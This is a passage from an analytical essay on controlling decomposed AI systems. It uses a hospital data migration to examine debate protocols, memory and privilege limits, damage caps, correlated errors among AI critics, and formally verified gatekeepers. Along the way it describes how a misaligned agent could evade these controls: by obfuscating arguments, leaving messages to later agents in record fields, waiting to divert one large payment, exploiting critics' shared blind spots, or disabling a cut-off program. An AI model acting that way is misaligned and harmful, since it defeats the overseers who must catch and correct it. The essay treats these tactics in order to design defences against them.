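Nobody knows how to break some tasks into steps. Ought found a small example in a film review. The critic never says the film is good but spends a paragraph describing the indignities that a woman called Ruth puts up with, and readers come away with a favourable impression that no single sentence conveys. Much expert judgment may be like this. A chemist can be justifiably confident that a compound will be toxic without being able to set out the reasons in steps that a layperson could check.

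Even when an argument divides neatly into steps, checking them may not reveal that it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters and physics questions. In debate, two sides argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The method is closely related to factored cognition, because the debaters break the dispute down until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew it was there. They called this an obfuscated argument.

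Their simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number known as RSA-2048. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but cannot tell which to attack without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range until there are millions of small claims, nearly all of them true.

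A judge who samples the steps will almost always find them correct, just as in an honest argument. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 at random gives a 1% chance of finding it. In the factoring example, the honest side could point out that factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find a flaw is little evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano found nothing comparable to point to in the physics arguments.

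These arguments are also fairly easy to construct. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would help the case, and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or free to assume many convenient falsehoods. The debater does not need to know which subclaims are false.

This is a serious problem for the open agency when its planners are very capable. A planner could defend a new drug with 10,000 small claims, and the managers could give each to a separate critic. If one claim is false and the critics cannot find it, the drug will still pass process supervision.

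### The reply from prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates each one's probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim where it thinks the estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges at the last level. The prover earns a reward only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

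Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the older rules, the opponent had to attack one subclaim and would probably pick a true one and lose. Now the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that the whole claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

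The proof that an honest prover can win requires stable arguments. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose a drug works if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of those supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the result, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion worthless. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the earlier definition of stability.)

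An honest prover with only an unstable argument may lose. This failure is safe because the protocol rejects a true claim rather than accepting a false one. But *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) acknowledges that the protocol would not be very useful if many relevant questions lacked stable arguments.

Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Barnes said that she was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol does not solve her original examples, and it excludes any argument in which every step has to be right. Her difficulty had always been how to tell good arguments of that kind from bad ones, and the protocol rejects both. Irving largely agreed, and added that the two AI systems must be similar, because a much stronger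 prover could make arguments that the estimator could not handle. An open agency would therefore need a critic at about the planner's level.

Attempts to train models this way have begun badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long passages of text. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and the ones training finds, not just the size of the models. That is hard to establish with a model this small, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training.

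Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent can win the debate by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, or can challenge a subclaim picked at random, with carefully chosen odds. If someone falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, they must misrepresent at least a quarter of the papers they cite, so each random check has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. But if they claim that 50 papers out of 99 support it, the opponent would have to check all 50. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

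With d levels of subclaims, the number of checks grows as ρ^d, and they also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. For a stable argument with 99 subclaims at each of five levels and ρ = 4, this means thousands of checks instead of 9.5 billion. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals the number of subclaims and the number of checks is not reduced. All this assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error among the major unsolved problems for debate.

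The hospital's managers can apply the idea of stability without the mathematics. They can ask the planners for several independent reasons to believe that no allergy record will be lost, and turn down a plan whose safety depends on 400 assumptions all being true. They will reject some good plans this way, perhaps including the best one.

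## Limiting what each component knows, remembers and can do

The hospital's managers will approve some bad plans, and their monitors will miss some bad steps. Other control techniques therefore limit the harm a component can do before anybody notices. Most of these limits are ordinary engineering practice, but each removes something the component could have used to do its job better.

### What a component remembers

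Developers usually finish training a model before they release it, and its weights (the numbers learned in training) can then stay fixed during use. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls such a model stable because it works without modifying itself. At the hospital, the model that passed the tests in March is therefore the same one that handles records in May, and one ward's strange data cannot permanently change it. But the model cannot learn from its mistakes. If it misreads an abbreviation in the first ward, it will probably misread it in the fortieth, unless somebody changes its instructions. Fixed weights also preserve any bad tendency the model already has, such as falsifying one politician's file.

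A model with fixed weights can still keep notes from one task to the next. Episodic use, in which every task starts from the same saved state, is meant to prevent that. Drexler points out that this is good engineering anyway, because the system behaves consistently and is easier to debug. The main safety benefit is that it hinders schemes that run over many tasks. An agent that restarts after loading each batch of records cannot remember which errors the monitors missed last week and then try a bigger one.

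This protection has two gaps. First, an agent could leave a message for its successors in the comment field of a converted record, or in a log that later agents read. Engineers therefore have to treat as memory any place where one task can write and a later task can read. The second gap is harder to close, because some schemes don't need memory. Every copy of a model could behave honestly until it saw a certain kind of opportunity, without remembering any plan from earlier tasks.

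Many long tasks also need memory. Without it, the hospital's agents would have to rediscover every week that the maternity ward's old software stored weights in pounds. Drexler's 2015 report suggests a narrow kind of memory for engineering design. One component, a curator, keeps a catalogue of past designs that are new enough and perform well enough, stored in a standard form with adjustable dimensions. The system as a whole then learns from experience, but only about designs.

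The hospital could keep a table with columns for the ward, the field, the old format and the conversion rule. A technician can test an entry such as "pounds, multiply by 0.4536" on fifty records before any agent relies on it. A free-text diary would hold far more, but it could also hold instructions to later agents or a flattering account of what an earlier one did. The table has no place for lessons that don't fit its columns, such as the fact that one consultant uses the same abbreviation for two drugs. Agents could submit such lessons as notes for a person to read and approve. That seems a reasonable compromise for a few notes a day, but probably not for thousands.

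### What a component knows

Drexler argued in 2019 that a component cannot use or pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. This makes restricting inputs attractive, because nobody has to understand what goes on inside the model. The restriction is strongest for arbitrary facts, because no model, however intelligent, can work out the vocabulary of Chinese from the laws of physics, or a long random password from a patient's blood tests.

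Limiting what a component knows is less effective when the model can infer the missing facts from other information. A hospital can remove names from its records, but a birth date, a postcode and a rare disease may still identify a patient. Drexler acknowledged in 2015 that when a system has samples of everyday knowledge about the world, how much it could infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

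Today's language models also know a great deal before the hospital gives them any information. The specialists Drexler described in 2015 would not have had such broad knowledge, but his 2019 translation system would, and he relied on keeping its task narrow rather than limiting what it knew. The hospital can still withhold specific information, such as account numbers, passwords and the monitors' schedule. This helps because a model that knows all about medical fraud still needs an account number to commit it.

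Missing context lowers the quality of a component's work. An agent that converts prescriptions without seeing allergies will not notice that a patient allergic to penicillin has been prescribed amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. The better a model is at noticing such problems, the more the hospital loses by withholding the information. Restriction can even make a system less safe, because a component that sees only a fragment of the work may not recognise that the whole is harmful.

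The hospital can also limit which components communicate with each other. If 20 components can all message one another, there are 190 pairs to watch. If each communicates only through the scaffolding, there are 20 connections, and engineers can log them all. Errors and leaked data then have fewer ways to spread, and collusion, which a later section discusses, becomes harder. The drawback is that a planner that needs a quick detail about a ward cannot directly query the agent that loaded it.

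### What a component can do

Under the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that dates from 1975, every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. The hospital's acting agents follow this rule if their accounts work only for one step of the plan. The rule limits damage and also makes it easier to investigate. If a record disappears, investigators need to examine only the few programs that could have deleted it.

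An agent may be able to do more than its list of permissions shows. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete records could give itself permission if it can edit the file that sets who can delete them, or get another program to edit it. Engineers have to follow these chains of steps to the end, and the chains change whenever somebody grants a new permission.

Requests for access can also serve as a warning. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. It would be expected to call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for making nerve poisons that could go into food should raise an alarm. People can interpret such a request without understanding the model that made it.

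Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to older software. A conventional program does much the same thing every time, so engineers can list the access it needs. Agents are useful because they work out the steps themselves, so nobody has the full list in advance. If a ward keeps its records in an unexpected place, the agent has to stop and wait for someone to give it access. Staff who tire of approving exceptions will be tempted to grant permanent, broad access, which would largely remove the protection.

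Budgets limit how much time, money and computation a component can use. They stop an agent from repeating a failed transfer all weekend, and they make long schemes harder to carry out. But a budget that is too tight can also be dangerous. An agent given ten minutes for a batch that needs thirty may skip the comparison with the old records.

Drexler expects more from the pressure to save resources. He argues that a system optimised hard for one task will have little capacity for anything else, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. His example was an efficient translation system, which would never plan a vehicle's path. During development, developers could even penalise computation more heavily than its actual expense warrants, to remove whatever the task doesn't need. The argument fits specialised software better than today's large language models, which can translate a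 letter and plan a route because their developers want them to do both. Even for specialised systems, Drexler claims only that a component will not perform unknown tasks that are both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its users' objectives. That doesn't rule out deciding to falsify one file, which takes almost no computation.

### Whether bounded tasks remove the motive

Drexler claims that bounded tasks give a component no reason to seek power. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goal can be. If so, a very intelligent system can have a goal as small as translating one sentence. Instrumental convergence, as Bostrom described it, applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. Translating the sentence takes seconds, so power that takes months to gather would not help. Drexler thinks that even the tasks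 of building and monitoring other AI systems can be bounded in this way.

He contrasts this with a system that can use the internet freely and aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges even the general claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* separates this claim from the further claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue power, and argues that the strength of both depends partly on what goals such agents are likely to have. If developers could reliably give a model only small goals, Drexler's argument would be very strong.

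A goal with a narrow subject can still give a system reason to use unlimited resources. Drexler recalls Minsky's remark, from around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The hospital's instruction to lose no allergy record has the same flaw, since one more backup server always makes a loss slightly less likely. The deadline and the $2 million budget limit the task, along with some level of reliability that the managers will accept.

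The model's goal also has to include these bounds, because a limit in the scaffolding restricts the model's actions but doesn't by itself change its goal. For example, if a model's goal is to play the best possible game of chess and a separate program cuts it off after three minutes, the model has a reason to disable that program.

Soares would expect difficult tasks to bring the danger back. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he argues that a system that keeps finding ways to succeed despite obstacles must be optimising fairly strongly, meaning that it steers the world into particular states. He considers this almost a tautology, though he allows that a system can be partly goal-oriented. An agent running a hospital migration, for example, may run into a broken server, a dispute with a supplier and a lost password. If it is good at getting round a lost password,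 it may also be able to get round passwords meant to keep it out.

Drexler can reply that in his design no single component has to be this persistent. An agent that meets an obstacle reports it and stops, and the planners and managers decide what to do. This is a good answer as long as developers accept the delays. The more obstacles they let one agent overcome by itself, the more Soares's argument applies to it.

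Developers choose a model's task but do not directly choose its aims, because training rewards what the model does. A model whose only aim is to finish the batch can produce exactly the same records as one that finishes the batch to keep itself in use. Giving a model a bounded task therefore does not guarantee that all its aims are bounded.

Drexler's answer concerns what is likely by default. His essay *The Resource Frame* argues that present AI systems apply their intelligence when somebody prompts them or gives them a role, because developers optimised them to perform tasks, not to survive on their own. This is a good reason not to assume that every capable model secretly wants to survive, but it does not rule out that some do. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* grants that the classic analysis is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. Its list of remaining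 risks, which it treats as problems for engineering and governance, includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while having other aims.

Bounded tasks probably remove one common reason for seeking power, and they have few drawbacks where the work is already divided. But a control technique has to work even if a model has another reason to seek power, so the hospital still needs to limit what each action can do.

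### How much a component can take before anybody notices

Suppose the hospital lets an agent pay contractors' invoices, and the agent is misaligned and diverts money to an outside account. No payment can exceed $2,000. Reviewers catch each bad payment with a probability of 5%, and when they catch one, the managers shut the agent down. On average the agent makes 1/0.05 = 20 bad payments, counting the one that reviewers catch, so

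expected loss = largest loss per action ÷ chance of catching each bad action = $2,000 ÷ 0.05 = $40,000

This is 2% of the hospital's budget. If reviewers can stop the payment they catch, the expected loss is $38,000. These are averages, and about one time in twenty the loss will pass $116,000 before anybody notices.

Either halving the cap or doubling the detection rate reduces the expected loss in this formula to $20,000, but the cap is more useful against an agent that waits. Suppose there is no cap, and a $1 million payment to the software supplier falls due in June. The agent pays every invoice honestly until then and diverts that one payment. Reviewers have only one chance to catch it, so at a 5% detection rate the expected loss is $950,000, even if they can stop whatever they catch. Raising the rate to 50% would still leave an expected loss of $500,000. To get back to $40,000, reviewers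 would have to catch 96% of such payments in time to stop them. With the cap, the agent would get $2,000 from its one theft.

The cap on each action therefore matters more than the detection rate. Starting every task afresh would not help, because each copy of the agent can follow the same rule of being honest about small sums.

A cap on single actions can fail in other ways. If 500 copies of the agent each divert $2,000 before the first review, the hospital loses $1 million, so the managers also need to cap the total value of unreviewed payments. The formula also assumes that each bad payment has an independent 5% chance of discovery. If reviewers always miss one type of false invoice, the agent can repeat it until the budget runs out. Many harmful actions also involve no payment, so a payment cap doesn't limit them. For example, changing one access setting could expose two million patients'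 records.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss further, but only if people discover the problem while they can still reverse the action. If a bank can recall a payment only within three days and reviewers take a week, they will discover a problem too late to recall the payment. The hospital could hold each payment until after the review, but contractors would wait longer for their money.

Dividing work into small actions also slows it down. Spending $2 million in payments of at most $2,000 takes at least 1,000 payments. Some actions cannot be divided, such as paying a supplier that wants $1 million in one transfer, or switching the emergency department to new software on a particular night. Managers should make those decisions themselves, and the caps on other actions give them more time to examine each one.

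The hospital also has to ask whether its limits would fail together. In 2015, Drexler raised the open question of which control measures are independent, so that their effects multiply, and which share a way of failing. If the same scaffolding enforces the payment cap, the permissions and the memory rules, one bug or one stolen administrator account could remove them all. The managers could ask the bank to enforce the $2,000 limit on its own computers, which the hospital's agents can't access.

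## Checking proposals with several critics or with proofs

Drexler's question about which safeguards are independent also applies to critics. If one of the hospital's critics overlooks the outside conversion service in a migration plan, another may notice it, but only if the two tend to overlook different things.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose three critics each miss 20% of bad plans, and the managers reject any plan that draws an objection. A bad plan gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is

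0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that 30% of each critic's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of data leak that none of the three knows about. These misses make up 6% of all bad plans (30% of 20%), and on them the critics fail together. Each critic misses another 14% for reasons of its own. The chance that all three miss a bad plan becomes

0.06 + 0.14³ = 0.06 + 0.0027 ≈ 0.063, or 6.3%

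(This is a slight simplification, because the separate misses can only fall on the other 94% of plans, but the exact figure also rounds to 6.3%.)

The common cause lets through almost eight times as many bad plans as independent critics would. Three critics still do much better than one, but adding more hardly helps. Ten critics with the common cause would still all miss 6% of bad plans, while ten independent critics would all miss about one in ten million.

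More critics also mean more false alarms. If each one objects to 10% of good plans, independently of the others, three critics will block 27% of the good plans and ten will block 65%. The managers could instead block a plan only when a majority objects, but then even three independent critics would let through 10.4% of bad plans.

The calculation assumes that bad plans fall into the blind spot only by chance. A misaligned planner that is a copy of its critics might work out what they overlook and write only plans of that kind, nearly all of which would pass. It could do this without the critics' cooperation, a separate danger that the next section covers.

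### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately from one specification, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed.

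The method depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

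Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other, and programs from different universities shared failures. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. If that is right, using critics from different companies will not be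 enough to prevent shared mistakes, because plans have harder parts too.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment had tested one small problem, and Knight and Leveson had concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless.

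Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures have to be extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently, because nobody can run enough tests. The hospital's case is easier. The managers could give their three critics 300 plans with known faults. All three critics should miss the faults in two or three of those plans if they fail independently, and in about 19 if the common cause above is present. A test of that size would tell the two apart, but only for the kinds of fault the managers thought to plant.

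Now that AI models write code cheaply, people are trying N-version programming again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews the results. In one study, a majority vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. A designer who multiplies the error rates together will therefore badly overestimate the gain.

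### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and from 71 models to another 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the group of 349, compared with about 13% for random choice, and 60% of the time in the group of 71, compared with 33%.

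These percentages cannot replace the 30% in the calculation above, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and do not measure how often that happens. But Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers, which is close to a critic's job. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

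similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.)

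Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve good marks. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate. A critic at the hospital might likewise overrate a planner that makes mistakes similar to its own.

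Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues saw this trend across 130 models. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old, and neither established the cause. If the trend continues, the open agency's AI critics would become less independent just as plans became too hard for people to judge.

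Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, on 1,000 questions that 100 people had also answered. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. However many such judges the panel had, it could not be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time, so even unanimous approval was weaker evidence than it looked.

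The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Kohli counted the majority view of the 100 people as correct, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Critics looking for a definite fault, such as a missing backup, might be more independent than these judges, but Kohli got a similar result when the models picked the better of two answers.

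Two other papers used different tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough estimates of quantities. The methods of calculation differ somewhat, but the results are close:

| Source | Panel | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 2.2 |
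| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models from 8 families | 2.9 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from one model | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different models (calculated) | 1.65 |

### Which differences between critics help

Giving one model several prompts does very little to make its errors independent. Kohli's panel was worth about two independent votes with each of three prompts, at two settings of randomness, and whether or not the judges reasoned step by step. In the estimation task, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. The hospital would therefore gain almost nothing by asking one critic thirty times.

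Choosing critics from different developers helps somewhat more. In *Hidden Clones*, errors correlated at 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 across families. But the developer's name is a poor guide to which models share errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from Google and from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both erred. The researchers knew of no announced connection between the two companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

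*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied probes, which are small programs that read a verdict on a claim from a model's internal activity. Two probes were both wrong on 8.4% of claims when their models came from the same family, and on 8.9% when their models came from different families. The comparison is slightly unfair to the mixed pairs, because some of the less accurate models had no relatives and so appeared only in those pairs. Errors were less correlated across families, but this made little difference to how often both probes were wrong. When the better of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed with it only a third to two-fifths of the time, and otherwise made the same mistake.

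Different training data should matter more than a different developer, but it is hard to obtain and study. Kim and colleagues could account for developer, architecture, size and accuracy, but not separately for training data. It may be better to measure the differences between models directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this for 703 pairs of models, using a measure of how differently the two models in each pair produce their outputs. The hospital's planted plans would also measure differences between models, but more crudely.

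The managers could also give critics different roles, such as checking costs or tracing where each record goes. This should help when a general reviewer would skim over the details. But if the critics are copies of one model and differ only in their prompts, they will probably still misread the same abbreviation.

Giving each critic different information looks more promising, although these studies did not test it. A critic that can see what the pharmacy dispensed in 1994 can notice that the converted record names a drug the patient never received. A critic that runs the plan on a copy of the database can observe the result instead of predicting it. But if every critic receives the same wrong description of the old software, they can all make the same mistake, however many companies they come from. Giving critics more information conflicts with the previous section's advice to restrict what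 components know, so the managers might give each critic one additional source rather than all of them.

A person may be the most independent critic available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures are for forecasting rather than reviewing, and they don't measure how closely a person's errors match a model's. Still, an hour of review by a pharmacist could easily be more useful than adding a fourth model as a critic.

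### A checker that does not have to trust the proposer

Some claims don't need critics to check them. Nobody knows the factors of RSA-2048, but if an AI model produced two numbers as the factors, any computer could check them by multiplying. The model's motives wouldn't matter, because it could not make the wrong numbers multiply to RSA-2048.

Formal proofs extend this to many other claims. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a precise language. A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, then confirms mechanically that every step follows from the rules, even if the proof took great ingenuity to find.

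The open agency architecture that davidad drafted in 2022 relies on this difference. It uses very capable AI to search for proofs, but in a way that "can only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". One of the methods he mentions is called branch and bound. Suppose the hospital wants to prove that no ward will lose its records for more than 60 minutes, whatever the load on the network. A trusted program can calculate a guaranteed upper limit for any range of loads, but for wide ranges the limit is crude:

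- For loads from 0 to 100%, the limit is 90 minutes, which settles nothing.
- For 0 to 50%, it is 40 minutes, so this half is safe.
- For 50 to 100%, it is 70 minutes, so the program has to split this half again.
- For 50 to 75% it is 50 minutes, and for 75 to 100% it is 58, which completes the proof.

An AI model suggests where to split. The proof takes a few steps if the suggestions are good and may take thousands if they are bad, but the trusted program calculates every limit itself. A misaligned model therefore could not make a 70-minute outage look like a 50-minute one, though it could waste time until the managers gave up.

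The proposer keeps some influence, since many plans may satisfy the same requirement and it chooses which one to prove. One reader of the draft warned that a system able to find such a plan is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". If the theorem leaves out something important, a misaligned proposer can use that omission to do harm.

### World model, specification, proof and gatekeeper

To prove anything about a plan's effects, the checker needs a description of the world in which the plan will run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple (davidad), Skalse and colleagues, calls this a world model. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a guaranteed limit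 on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from no model at all, through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect and a model that human experts have fully audited, to one with a proven connection to the laws of physics. The model need not predict everything. If it leaves open whether a nurse will edit a record during the transfer, for example, the proof must hold in both cases. davidad's draft uses the same idea throughout. Its method is to accept only plans that are safe under every model in a set, in the hope that one of the models is close to the truth.

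*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the British programme, combines these parts into a gatekeeper, which lets an AI agent operate only within limits that people have agreed for that application. Some AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, which people then audit. Others search for the proof, and a formally verified checker confirms it. A third group trains the agent to be easier to prove things about.

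In an open agency, a proof-checking program can do the critics' job wherever the requirement is precise enough. A misaligned planner gains nothing by writing persuasively, because persuasive wording does not affect the program's result.

### How good the model of the world has to be

A proof applies to a model of the hospital, which may differ from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved certain to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 500 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is only 61%. Raising it to 99.5% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

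Many people doubt that anyone can build such accurate models of complicated situations. In a comment on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), one critic found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the Large Hadron Collider. The critic also did not believe the method could prove a robot factory safe, and doubted that governments and companies would pay for it.

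Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. They add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that in their method these assumptions are at least written down.

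The last point is right, and useful to anyone who has to audit a plan. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. It may show that accurate models can exist inside a machine, but the gatekeeper needs models that people can check, and those could be much harder to get. A model also can't include uncertainty about something that none of the people who built it thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. The drug developer from earlier sections would still need experiments.

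### What has become of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme has moved towards the cases where this problem is mildest. It began in 2024 to demonstrate gatekeepers in fields such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that general models were improving faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled the next phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

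Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and davidad advises it. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that £18 million has moved from the cancelled AI work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, a central hope of the original plan. The programme has £59 million in total and ends in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, £22 million of this supports eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

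This is much less ambitious than the original aim, but it is sensible. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a computer, so engineers can describe everything that might happen much more completely than they could for a ward. Ammann also cites a good precedent, an American defence programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs used to take far too much human work for large systems, and the programme is betting that AI will reduce that work.

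In the open agency, proofs may be most useful for the scaffolding, since one bug there could remove several of the hospital's limits at once. Engineers might be able to prove that no message from an acting agent can change its own permissions, or that the software never deletes an old record before comparing both copies. These are statements about code, so proving them requires only a small world model, and they hold however capable the agent becomes. That makes them some of the most durable safeguards available to a decomposed system, although Ammann's programme has yet to show how far the approach extends.

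### When the specification is wrong

A correct proof about software can still prove the wrong property. Suppose the hospital correctly proves, using an accurate world model, that every entry in the old database's allergy field will appear in the new database. But for some years the doctors in one ward typed allergies into their free-text notes, so those patients have an empty allergy list in the new system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* raises the same problem with panels of critics, which judge the work against a specification that they did not write and cannot question.

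As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is therefore also developing tools that show people odd cases and hidden assumptions. davidad notes in his draft that people judge formal statements badly, even when these are only a few hundred lines long. He hopes that good specifications will be short, and that people can review them line by line, as Google's engineers review code. AI assistants can help, but he warns that reading their explanations does not replace understanding the specification itself.

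So the managers still need critics, especially for the specification. If the model that wrote it also reviews it, it will probably assume again that allergies are in the allergy field, while a nurse who has worked on that ward might not.

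## Whether the components would collude

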